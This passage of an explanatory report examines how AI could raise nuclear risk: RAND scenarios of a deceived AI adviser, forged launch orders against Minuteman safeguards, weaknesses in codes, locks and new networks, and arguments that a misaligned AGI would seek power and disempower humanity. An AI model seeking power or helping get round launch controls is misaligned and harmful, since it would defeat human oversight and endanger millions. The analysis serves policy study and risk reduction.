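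A real break-in also has a claim to that credit. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, a consulting firm's column on the history of computing, Nelson's bill stalled in 1978, 1980, 1982 and 1983, and gained support only after a break-in by teenagers seemed to repeat the film's plot. In 1983 young hackers known as the 414s had entered computers at a New York cancer hospital and at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Television covered the 414s and the film together, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone. The executive branch was also working on a law. In April 1984 a White House lawyer noted in *Computer Crime Legislation* (Roberts, 1984) that the Justice Department wanted its own bill cleared quickly because a congressman was about to move his.

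Some lawmakers thought the film had drawn attention to the wrong threat. The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials held hearings in the autumn of 1983. Its report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), concluded that the press was fixated on hackers, while the greatest threat came from people with authorised access. That finding applies to nuclear systems too, since an insider already has some of the access that an outside hacker would need to gain.

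### Science fiction in military argument

David Kirby, who studies the scientists who advise film-makers, generalised from this episode when he described the "WarGames Effect" to MEL Magazine. In his account, experts help to make a frightening film so that the public or the government will act on their concern. His other examples include *Contagion*, on which disease specialists worked, and two asteroid films from 1998, whose advisers wanted people to take the risk of impacts seriously. These cases show that experts try to use films this way, but they are weaker evidence of how often it works, because nobody keeps a record of the films that frightened audiences and changed nothing.

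Fiction can also make a technology more attractive. According to New America, a council of science fiction writers and aerospace professionals wrote reports that supplied some of the language for Reagan's 1983 speech on the missile defence project that critics called "Star Wars". The computer scientist David Parnas later resigned from the project's computing panel because he didn't think the software, parts of which used AI, could be made trustworthy enough.

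Policy writers have also influenced fiction. In the late 1950s the strategist Herman Kahn imagined computerised "doomsday machines" to illustrate how *not* to run nuclear strategy. Novelists and film-makers borrowed the idea, and versions of it appear in *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator*.

Officials have since adopted the language of those films. Reynolds (2023) collected examples from American defence leaders in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2016 General Paul Selva spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what is in the mind of an intelligent machine with the power to kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines made decisions faster, even if they made them badly.

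Work's question almost reverses the lesson of *Terminator 2*. In the film, the mistake is to let a machine make decisions at all, whereas Work worried about lacking machines that an enemy had. Reynolds thinks such talk feeds a belief that the country with the most advanced technology will be safest, and draws attention away from duller systems already in use, such as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that processes data for human decision-makers. His examples are quotations, so they show that officials refer to films when they explain AI, but not whether any of them would have bought different weapons if they hadn't seen *The Terminator*.

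### RAND's workshops

Policy analysts have also written scenarios, usually with the films in mind as examples to avoid. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. The workshops had sixteen, nineteen and fifteen participants, including AI researchers, nuclear weapons experts and officials from the Pentagon and the State Department. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the results.

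The first workshop began with geopolitics, on the theory that it is easier to predict than AI. Participants worked through four futures: Russia gains a clear nuclear advantage over the United States, China reaches parity with both, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to force an Indian army to withdraw, or a collapsing North Korea lashes out at its neighbours. They then asked which uses of AI would tempt the governments involved. In these scenarios AI makes an existing crisis harder to manage, whereas in the films the machine usually creates the crisis.

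One of Geist and Lohn's two cases is about finding hidden missiles. Russia and China carry many of theirs on vehicles that keep moving, so that some would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. An AI that combined data from many sensors might locate them. RAND's modelling suggests that locating a launcher wouldn't be enough to destroy it, because it can move while the attacking missile is in flight. Even with a flight time of ten minutes, the United States would need three 475-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher. With cruise missiles fired from close range, one or two warheads would be enough.

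An AI could be dangerous here even if it didn't work very well. A government that *believed* its missiles were about to become visible might build more of them, or fire first in a crisis. This scenario involves none of the three routes to a launch, because the AI has no power to fire, doesn't break into any system and doesn't deceive anyone. The people who order the launch have full authority to do so.

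The second case, the "trusted adviser", is closer to deception. A program that had beaten the world champion at Go might progress to computer strategy games and then, perhaps by 2040, to parts of military wargames. Commanders who watched it win would begin to value its advice as much as their staff's, or more. But its record would come from games, and there has never been a nuclear exchange for it to learn from. Geist and Lohn point out that human advisers have the same problem.

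An enemy would also try to fool the AI. Attackers might hack the system, corrupt its training data, or adapt their own behaviour to mislead it. The last method requires no access to the system. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker who discovers a pattern of launches that the AI classifies as safe, and who strikes while it still reports no threat. This is the opposite of the error in *WarGames*, where the screens show missiles that don't exist.

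The participants disagreed about whether leaders would ever listen to such an adviser. Some were sure that people would keep computers out of decisions about nuclear war, while others called that unrealistic. The split seemed generational, with younger participants more comfortable with the idea. Some participants were also optimistic that a reliable AI might reduce false alarms or help verify treaties. One subgroup suggested that an AI could itself serve as the arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations without human input. Colossus gives itself roughly the same job, but it also controls missiles.

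### Six ways to raise the risk

A later chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, written for a book on global catastrophic risk, has a broader scope. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions. They doubt that swarms of armed drones will cause a catastrophe on that scale soon, and think military AI is much more likely to cause one by making nuclear war more probable. They give six ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, which the table below sorts by route.

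| How AI raises the risk | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|
| AI in launch decisions | Software authorises a launch or chooses targets without supervision | Delegation |
| Faster conflict | Leaders rush because they think the enemy's AI is quicker | None: people decide, with less time |
| AI in supporting systems | A failure in a power grid or intelligence system spreads to nuclear command | Depends on what fails |
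| Distorted information | Disinformation makes it hard to agree on what is happening in a crisis | Deception |
| AI-assisted hacking | An attacker disrupts nuclear command or causes an unauthorised launch | Intrusion |
| AI elsewhere in the armed forces | Naval drones track submarines, which makes a first strike look winnable | None: leaders launch on purpose |

Only the first and fifth look much like the films. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating launch decisions, though they wouldn't rule it out. They mention an unauthorised launch only when discussing hacking, and there they spend more time on the danger Cortino and Murphy describe, that the victim of a break-in will misread it. This could happen partly because some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces, so a country could break into what it thought was a conventional system and appear to be attacking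 the nuclear forces.

They also use the category of catalytic escalation, in which a third party provokes two others into nuclear war by interfering with one side's command system. Skynet starts its war in a similar way. In the policy version, the third party could be a state or a terrorist group, and its AI need only be a good tool.

### Why most analysts leave out the takeover

Geist and Lohn set aside what they call the "Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent AIs attacking humanity with nuclear weapons. They reason that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would make nuclear policy irrelevant, because a benevolent one would prevent nuclear war and a hostile one would have many ways to kill people besides missiles. This is a fair reason for nuclear planners to study something else, but it doesn't show that a takeover is impossible. They also pass over a middle case,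 in which a fallible AI that is very good at hacking works for a person who wants a launch, and when they discuss hacking, the AI is usually the one being hacked.

Policy writers also have practical reasons to choose the scenario of a misleading AI adviser. It requires fewer assumptions, because the adviser needs no launch codes and no goals of its own. Governments can also respond to this risk by testing decision aids against simulated attackers, or by agreeing with a rival not to station weapons within a short flight of the rival's mobile launchers. No comparable policy would obviously restrain a hostile superintelligence.

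One assumption behind RAND's choice now looks weaker. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that most AI experts didn't regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by observing that many researchers and decision-makers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. RAND itself returned to the scenario of a hostile machine in 2025, with a study of whether AI could cause human extinction.

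The writers who still include an AI takeover among their scenarios are mostly those who worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list it first among five catastrophic risks. They argue that developers may create an AGI whose goals conflict with human values, that it would seek power and resources because these help with almost any goal, and that it would be capable enough to succeed. This argument doesn't depend on nuclear missiles, because an AI could disempower humanity by other means, so making silos harder to hack wouldn't answer it.

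Another risk on their list could lead to nuclear war before any such machine exists. Suppose governments believe that the first country to build AGI will be able to dominate all the others. A country that is falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can, particularly if the leading country can't credibly promise to hold back. President Sloane faces a similar choice in *The Final Reckoning*, but there the Entity really is taking over the world's arsenals. In a preventive war, the AI might be unfinished or much less powerful than the attacker feared.

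## The safeguards on American missiles and warheads

A computer break-in of the kind General Vessey discussed with President Reagan would not by itself launch a missile, because the United States has put a series of separate checks between its computer networks and a nuclear explosion. The fullest public guide to these checks is *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons. "Surety" is the official word for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control.

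The chapter distinguishes reliability from safety. A reliable weapon works when the president orders its use, and a safe one stays inert at all other times, including during a plane crash, fire or lightning strike, even if nobody is there to intervene. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of nuclear command, calls these two aims positive and negative control. They are the "always" and "never" of the old rule, and a change that helps one can easily harm the other.

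### Proving that the president gave the order

The president proves their identity with a card known as the biscuit. Knight-Boyle (2025) describes it in *All the King's Weapons* as a piece of plastic with a random code, which a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates every day.

Presidents have not always kept the card safe. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card still in a pocket. The FBI later found it in a hospital bin.

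Neither loss put anyone close to a launch. Anyone who found a card would also have had to get onto the Pentagon war room's secure conference, which the president normally joins through a White House military office, and then persuade senior officers, some of whom know the president personally. An AI that can imitate voices might help with the persuasion, but it would still need the card's code and a place on the call.

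A forger could also bypass the president and send a false order directly to the missile crews. This first check wouldn't stop that, because the crews don't speak to the president and have to judge the order by the message.

### A forged order reaches a launch crew

An AI, or a person using one, might try to get a Minuteman III crew to obey a false emergency action message ordering an attack. The crew works about 60 feet underground. When the Air Force demonstrated the launch sequence to journalists, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that crews work through a long checklist and confirm every step aloud.

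In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force press office, Wiese quotes Captain Tyler Remkus, who evaluates missile crews, as saying that the missile complex is "off the grid" and that "nobody could hack in". In more detail, Remkus claims only that the launch centres and silos don't exchange data with outside computers in most situations. Isolation from the internet keeps out an ordinary hacker, but orders must still come in from outside, and isolation can't show whether they are genuine.

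To check that an order is genuine, the officers open a locked safe and compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. According to the National Park Service, which runs a preserved Minuteman site, both officers had to agree that a message was authentic before they unlocked the box containing the launch keys. Hays adds that the codes on the cards are time-sensitive, so old ones don't work. Someone who broke into the crew's computers couldn't read the codes there, because the card is kept in the safe. But matching codes must also exist wherever officers write genuine orders, so those places need protection too.

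An AI's skill with language would be little help at this point, because the message is too short to persuade anyone and the crew only checks its codes.

A message that passes the check must also contain a code that unlocks, or "enables", the missiles. Major Christopher Picinni, who managed such codes for the Air Force, told Wiese that enabling a missile is like cocking a pistol. The crew doesn't have this code until an order arrives, so two rogue officers couldn't unlock the missiles by themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* reports that the Air Force changes the missiles' launch codes every year. Crews have to travel to the launch sites, where a visit can take up to 20 hours, but this means that nobody needs to send the new codes to the missiles over a network.

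The officers must then turn a key and three other switches at the same moment, according to Wiese. In the Cold War launch centre described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the key switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. A successful turn counts as one "launch vote", and a launch requires votes from two crews. Five crews share each group of 50 missiles, according to Knight-Boyle. An aircraft can supply a vote if the other launch centres are out of action.

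| Check | What the forger would need | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| President's identity | Nothing, if the order goes straight to the crews | None |
| Communications | A way to send on a channel that the crews monitor | Information or physical presence, depending on the channel |
| Authentication | Current codes that match the sealed cards | Information |
| Unlocking | The current enabling code | Information |
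| Key turn | Two officers who believe the order | Human cooperation, by people in the launch centre |
| Second vote | Another crew that believes it | Human cooperation |

The codes protect against a forged order far more than the keys do. The keys and the second vote protect well against an officer who goes mad or takes a bribe, because that officer would have to recruit three other people. They protect much less against a perfect forgery, because a forger could broadcast it to many crews at once, as the war room does with genuine orders, and codes that satisfied one pair of officers would also satisfy the next.

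An officer might still find the order suspicious, for example because there was no crisis in the news, and refuse to turn the key. But Wiese says that several launch centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. If the codes were right, the other crews would have good reason to think that this launch was authorised.

An attacker could also try to send commands to the silos without fooling anybody. The attacker would not need the human cooperation in the table, but the technical task would be harder, because it would require imitating two launch centres and would still require the enabling code.

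### Two people at a time

Outside the launch centre, the main protection against insiders is the two-person rule. It requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Hays describes the same principle in split knowledge, where no single person has all the information needed to arm or fire a weapon. On a submarine, according to Knight-Boyle, a launch reportedly takes four people: the captain and the officers responsible for navigation, missiles and launch control.

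The Pentagon screens everyone who does this work. Candidates need a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a check of their personnel file, proof that they are qualified and an interview. Supervisors keep evaluating them and remove those who no longer meet the standard. Wiese says the Air Force uses the programme to find both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn the key when ordered. The screening therefore serves the "always" goal as well as the "never" goal, and it may remove some of the officers most likely to question a forged order.

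Crews don't always follow the rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites an Associated Press report that launch officers twice left the blast door of their centre open in 2013 while one of them slept. One officer at a time may nap on duty, but both must be awake if the door is open. The Air Force punished the four officers involved. Neither incident came close to causing a launch, but they show that written rules are only partial evidence of what crews do.

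An AI can't be the second person in the room or take a code card out of a safe, so it would need a human helper, such as an insider it had bribed, blackmailed or deceived. The House subcommittee that examined computer security after *WarGames* also ranked people with authorised access as a greater threat than hackers. The two-person rule reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because an attacker must find either two such helpers or one who can get past an alert colleague.

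### Locks inside the weapon

The United States also puts safeguards in the weapons themselves. The best known is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. A presidential memorandum of June 1962 dealt with such locks for weapons in NATO countries, where American bombs were kept on allied bases. Hays writes that the Cuban missile crisis later that year made the effort more urgent, because some of President Kennedy's advisers had felt at times that they were losing control of the forces.

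Not every weapon has every device. The Pentagon's chapter describes the code that missile crews must receive from outside as a feature of the whole missile system, and lists PALs separately. Some weapons also have a system that lets their guards disable them without an explosion, or one that automatically destroys vital parts if it detects tampering. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* says such measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay is enough if guards can recover a stolen weapon before the thief gets past the lock, and current security policy requires them to attempt recovery immediately.

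A different set of devices prevents accidental detonation. Designers enclose the parts needed for a nuclear explosion in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Switches called strong links let current through the barrier. Each one does so only after receiving a specific pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and it locks if it receives any other pattern. The computer in *WarGames* finds its launch codes by trying combinations until one works, a method that would fail against a strong link.

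Modern safety rules call for two independent strong links. The pattern for the first represents human intent and can't be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The pattern for the second is usually stored in a subsystem that releases it only after its sensors detect the right kind of flight. A missile's warhead should climb through the atmosphere, spend a period in space and fall back into the atmosphere, and a departure from that course disables it. In *Colossus*, the computer punishes its makers by exploding missiles that are still in their silos. Designers of real warheads built the flight sensors partly to prevent such a detonation.

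Weak links are a safeguard in case the barrier itself fails, for instance in an aircraft fire. They are parts that the weapon needs to detonate, but they fail at fairly low levels of heat or shock. Designers try to place them next to the strong links so that both are exposed to the same fire. The weak link should fail before the strong link or the barrier does, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

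The Pentagon sets numerical limits for these safeguards. In normal conditions, before the proper signals arrive, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For 400 weapons, the number of Minuteman missiles in silos, the combined limit is about one in 2.5 million. In an accident such as a crash or fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. A natural signal such as lightning must also have far less than a one in a million chance of opening a strong link. If the two links were completely independent, the chance of such signals opening both would be below one in a trillion. A shared flaw would invalidate this calculation, which is one reason the two links have different patterns.

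None of these figures measures the risk from an attacker. Lightning will almost never produce the right pattern by chance, but someone who had stolen the pattern could produce it every time. A regulator can reasonably estimate the odds of fires and crashes, because they don't adapt to the defences, but has no comparable way to calculate the odds that a spy or an AI will obtain a secret.

The forger in the example would also need the warhead to receive the human-intent signal and go through a normal flight. A crew that believed the order and followed the usual procedure would presumably supply both. The warhead's safeguards would therefore do little to stop a successful forgery, but they would seriously hinder someone who got control of a missile by an irregular route. Even a missile with an inert warhead could be disastrous, because Russian radar operators could not tell that it was harmless.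 According to Hays, nobody can disable an American land-based missile in flight, so every useful check has to come before launch.

### Why the checks have to be quick

These checks have to fit into a very short time. The Congressional Research Service estimates that missiles from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in about half that. It quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying the launch system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision. Knight-Boyle thinks the war room could send the order within a minute of receiving it, faster than the two or three minutes in Blair's timeline.

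A crew can compare two codes in seconds, which is fast enough for a launch. Telephoning the war room to confirm a surprising order, or waiting an hour to see whether an attack had really happened, would take too long. A submarine captain who radioed back with a question might also give away the submarine's position. The system therefore depends on a few quick tests that give a clear yes or no, and these check where the order came from but not whether the reason for it was sound.

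The president is also under pressure to act quickly. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, as saying that planners built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Official policy assumed that the country could absorb a first wave of attacks and then respond, but Butler said the planners never accepted this in practice. If he was right, leaders could have too little time to discover that a warning was false, even if all the physical and procedural safeguards worked.

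The need to be able to launch even after a devastating attack also creates more routes to protect, because an intruder might try to imitate any of the backup arrangements. The backup command posts, radio links and launch aircraft exist so that an enemy can't prevent retaliation by destroying one war room or one set of cables. They also cover equipment faults like the one that cut a base off from 50 of its missiles in 2010. If the command centres on the ground stop working, Hays writes, a senior officer aboard one of the aircraft can direct nuclear operations under secret rules for passing on authority.

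Designers have sometimes chosen the slower option. Hays points out that they deliberately used PALs to add delay, so that people would have a last chance to intervene. An AI system tuned for speed might treat that delay as a fault to remove.

Some people propose giving up the option of launching before enemy warheads land, to allow more time for checking. The Congressional Research Service sets out both sides of the argument. Critics of prompt launch say that a president who couldn't act within 30 minutes would have time to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, and that having both options helps to deter an attack. They also doubt that any president would mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. The critics have the better case on forged or mistaken orders, since a delay gives everyone in the chain a chance to notice the error.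 Whether the change would be wise overall also depends on how an enemy would respond to it.

### Were the codes once all zeros?

There has already been one public argument about whether the Air Force put speed ahead of safety in its Minuteman force. Blair wrote in a 2004 essay that the code for unlocking the missiles had been 00000000. In his account, the Air Force went against the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive because it worried more about delaying an authorised launch than about an unauthorised one.

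After the claim spread in the press, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. The military replied that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair had by then founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons, so both he and the military had a stake in the dispute.

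Blair (2015) answered by citing a technical manual from June 1973, which says that the switches for entering the code "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist of the period included a step for turning a separate switch to unlock the missiles, but none for entering any other number. From 1977, a new panel required the crew to enter a code that came with the launch order. Blair also quotes the official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles at the time. According to that history, the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, and in future the code would arrive in an emergency action message.

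These documents support Blair on the main point. The command's own history shows that before 1977 the launch centres contained whatever the crews needed to unlock the missiles. That matters more than the actual digits, and it remains true even if the Air Force might say that the zeros were a switch setting and never counted as a code. A forger in 1970 would have needed to get a message past the authentication check, but wouldn't have needed an unlocking code as well. Guessing the zeros was never enough to start a war, because two officers still had to turn their keys and a second launch centre still had to agree.

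According to Blair, the change came about because the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. The remaining officers would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one of them sleep during a shift, which many had already been doing against the rules. The official history confirms that the new equipment was meant to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". The equipment compensated for relaxing the rule on sleep, and Blair calls it the first technical obstacle to an unauthorised launch. For fifteen years before that, the missiles had depended on the crews' discipline more than most outsiders realised.

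### Sentinel and the newer networks

The Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman III with a new missile, Sentinel, and to build new silos, command centres and communications for it. The project will involve more than 5,000 miles of fibre-optic cable linking launch centres across five states, according to Defense One (2026), though new cable does not in itself connect a missile to the internet. Sentinel also depends heavily on software, which its designers will have to protect against attackers who know far more about modern computers than about the equipment in a Minuteman launch centre.

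Picinni described the old system's advantage as "protection through antiquity", because most modern computers can't communicate with it. This makes an attack harder, but only while few outsiders understand the old machines, and it doesn't stop an insider who has worked with them for years. Old equipment is also hard to repair. Sentinel's managers expect a modular design that they can adapt as threats change, which should make flaws easier to fix. But anyone who can update the software can change what it does, so the system for delivering updates will need as much protection as the launch centres.

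The latest official findings suggest that the software is far from finished. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, reported in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* that software development was slower than expected and that the Air Force and its contractors had not settled the software's design, or even the measures they would use to track its progress. Testers cannot properly assess the system's security until its design is settled.

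The GAO estimated that Sentinel would first fly in March 2028, about four years late, and cost at least $141 billion. The Air Force disputed the date, telling Stars and Stripes (2026) that the programme had made great progress since the GAO's reports and that a first flight was possible in 2027. In *Delivering deterrence*, the Air Force promised to finish restructuring the programme by the end of 2026 and to have the first missiles ready for service in the early 2030s.

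Even if the Air Force is right, both missiles will be in use for years. The GAO says that the Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. It also found that the Air Force had no plan for managing the risks of the transition, which Air Force leaders call the most complex building project in the service's history. Guards and maintenance crews will have to learn a new system while protecting the old one. The GAO wants early tests of the new launch sites, because the Pentagon can't update its security policies, or train guards to follow them, until it knows how those sites work.

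The Pentagon is also modernising the wider command system, NC3. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that it will spend $154 billion on running and modernising the system between 2025 and 2034, including on new warning and communications satellites and command aircraft. Hays expects the shift from analogue to digital equipment to make NC3 faster and more resilient, but also to create weaknesses where old and new parts meet. Attackers could plant malware, send false data or block traffic there. Congress requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack, and official audits have found problems in related systems.

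Satellite certification, a less visible safeguard, is also becoming harder to maintain. Before the Pentagon relies on a satellite for nuclear command, the satellite must pass a strict certification showing that it won't introduce errors or ambiguity into the chain. That is manageable for a few large, single-purpose satellites. Hays explains that the newer approach spreads the work over many smaller satellites, some commercial, and that some of these may feed data into NC3 without being certified. An uncertified sensor can't supply launch codes, so the immediate danger is bad warning data.

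### What the public record leaves open

Outsiders can learn the principles of these safeguards but can't check most of the details. Hays notes that there is no unclassified information about how modern PALs work, and that the rules for certifying NC3 systems are also secret. The Pentagon's chapter says that some weapons lack some features, without saying which. This secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but the public must largely trust the Air Force's account of how well the safeguards work. The dispute over the zeros shows why some people hesitate to do that.

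The numerical safety limits are requirements, and nobody could confirm that weapons meet them just by counting accidents. A stockpile of a few thousand weapons would almost certainly have no failures whether the chance of one was one in a billion or one in a million. Engineers have to estimate such small risks by analysing and testing the parts. The Pentagon does test physical security with realistic exercises in which one team attacks and another defends.

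Records of everyday performance are harder to interpret. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They include mechanical failures, security lapses and some deliberate violations of safety rules. The total depends partly on whether small faults are reported or hidden, and it doesn't show whether any incident came close to a launch or an explosion.

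The United States has kept Minuteman missiles on alert since 1962 without an unauthorised launch. This is good evidence that the safeguards can handle ordinary accidents and the occasional unreliable officer. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop a capable attacker trying to steal the codes, because the public doesn't know whether anyone has seriously tried.

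## Government promises of human control and systems for automatic retaliation

The safeguards on American missiles depend on the government wanting to keep people in control. A government that changed its mind could remove those people without breaking into any system, as NORAD does in the film *WarGames*. Handing control to a machine is therefore a political choice, and the evidence about it comes from governments' promises, their laws and the systems they have built.

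Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. North Korea has passed a law that threatens automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system that could have carried out much of a retaliatory launch by itself.

### What each government has said

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made the promise in a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which also recognises Russia and China as nuclear powers. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects this promise and the ones that followed.

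China made its first such commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), who had argued for such an agreement, called it a "valuable first step".

| State | Main statements | What stays in human hands |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 paper, 2024 agreement with China, 2026 report to the NPT conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
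| Britain | June 2022 defence AI strategy, 2022 paper | "Political control" of the weapons, and all critical actions |
| France | 2022 paper, cited again in its 2026 NPT report | All critical actions |
| China | 2024 agreement, November 2025 white paper | The decision to use the weapons, "ultimate responsibility" and control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | 2026 report to the NPT conference | A "decisive role" for human judgement |
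| India | Statements in February and October 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Supports human control of decisions to use the weapons |
| Israel, North Korea | None | No promise |

Pakistan's statement is the weakest of the seven. It supports a principle that other states have adopted and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but makes no direct promise about Pakistan's own weapons. Pakistan also endorsed the document from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which calls human control of nuclear decisions "especially crucial".

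The number of promises has grown quickly. In October 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from a Stockholm peace research institute, listed Russia, India, Israel and North Korea as states without a clear official position. Russia and India have both since made statements on the issue. Israel has an extra reason to stay silent, because it doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

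The Trump administration has opposed international rules on military AI, but in May 2026 it repeated the Biden administration's commitment to human control almost word for word. The repetition is better evidence of a settled policy than any single declaration.

### What the wording covers

A promise about "the decision to use nuclear weapons" covers only one of the five steps in a launch. A government could automate the other four (warning, assessment, transmission and execution) without breaking it. Software could detect an attack, rate its own confidence and show the president one recommended response beside a countdown, and the government would still be keeping its promise as long as the president gave the order.

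The 2022 wording is much broader than the 2024 wording. "Informing" a decision covers warning and assessment, and "executing" it covers the launch message and the crews who act on it. Replacing the officers in the launch centres with relays would break the 2022 promise but perhaps not the 2024 one.

But even the broad wording is vague. Su and colleagues point out that governments haven't said which actions they consider critical. "Involvement" might mean an officer who studies the sensor data herself, or one who glances at a program's conclusion and passes it on. Armed forces are already making such choices. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret vast streams of data.

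The Pentagon has had a more exact definition for weapons in general since 2012. It counts a person as "in the loop" if the weapon needs a human operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it does not need their approval to attack. In the future Pranay Vaddi imagined, the president would decide to use nuclear weapons, but autonomous weapons would choose what to hit, so nobody would be in the loop for that choice by the Pentagon's definition.

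The American promise may also leave a gap during a war. It covers decisions to "initiate" and to "terminate" nuclear use but doesn't mention the ones in between, many of which Chris McGuire expected AI to make. The text leaves unclear whether each new strike would count as initiating nuclear use.

Congress used narrower language in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, the section makes it American policy that AI must not weaken the principle that people have to take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This best protects the last steps of a launch, because it assumes the president has already decided. If a president ordered in advance that software should send the launch message whenever certain conditions were met, the president's lawyers might claim that this complied with the act as long as crews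 still turned their keys.

In a December 2024 comment to the UN, Russian officials objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law doesn't define them. The objection is fair, but it also suits a government that would rather not commit itself. Su and colleagues quote Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile forces, as saying in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical". He explained that engineers had not yet fully developed AI even for some routine tasks, a reason that will weaken as the technology improves.

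### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer to automatic retaliation than any other country is known to have done. Its system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee a counterattack even if an American strike killed the leadership. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and couldn't reach the high leadership, it automatically gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer who operated the system.

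The journalist David Hoffman describes the sequence in more detail in his history *The Dead Hand*, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command. Leaders first had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then checked for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether it had lost contact with the high command. If all these conditions were met, a small team of duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet officials also considered a version without the officers but did not build it.

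People therefore took part twice, first when the leaders activated the system and again when the crew in the bunker decided whether to launch. The crew would have been poorly placed to judge, because they would have known little except that bombs had exploded and Moscow was silent, and they couldn't have telephoned anyone to ask why. They might still have refused to launch, but nobody can say how likely that was.

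Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Without it, the leader would feel pressure to fire before the enemy's missiles landed. This serious argument addresses General Butler's complaint that American planners pushed presidents towards an early launch. Real explosions are also much harder to fake than radar tracks. But the benefit depends on leaders waiting, and during the crisis the system would leave the last decision to a few isolated officers.

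Perimeter was secret, so like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Karakaev said in 2011 that it was still in service, and outsiders don't know how much Russia has changed it. If it still works as Yarynich described, it is hard to reconcile with Russia's 2026 promise of strict oversight by the "highest military and political leadership", because it is meant to keep working after those leaders are dead. Russia could reply that the leaders exercise their oversight when they switch it on.

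The original system followed fixed rules, which engineers could write down and check. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a successor based on machine learning would be harder to understand, so its operators might not know why it had reported an attack.

### North Korea's law

North Korea's law on its nuclear forces, passed in September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons. It also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan made in advance, if a hostile attack puts the command system "in danger".

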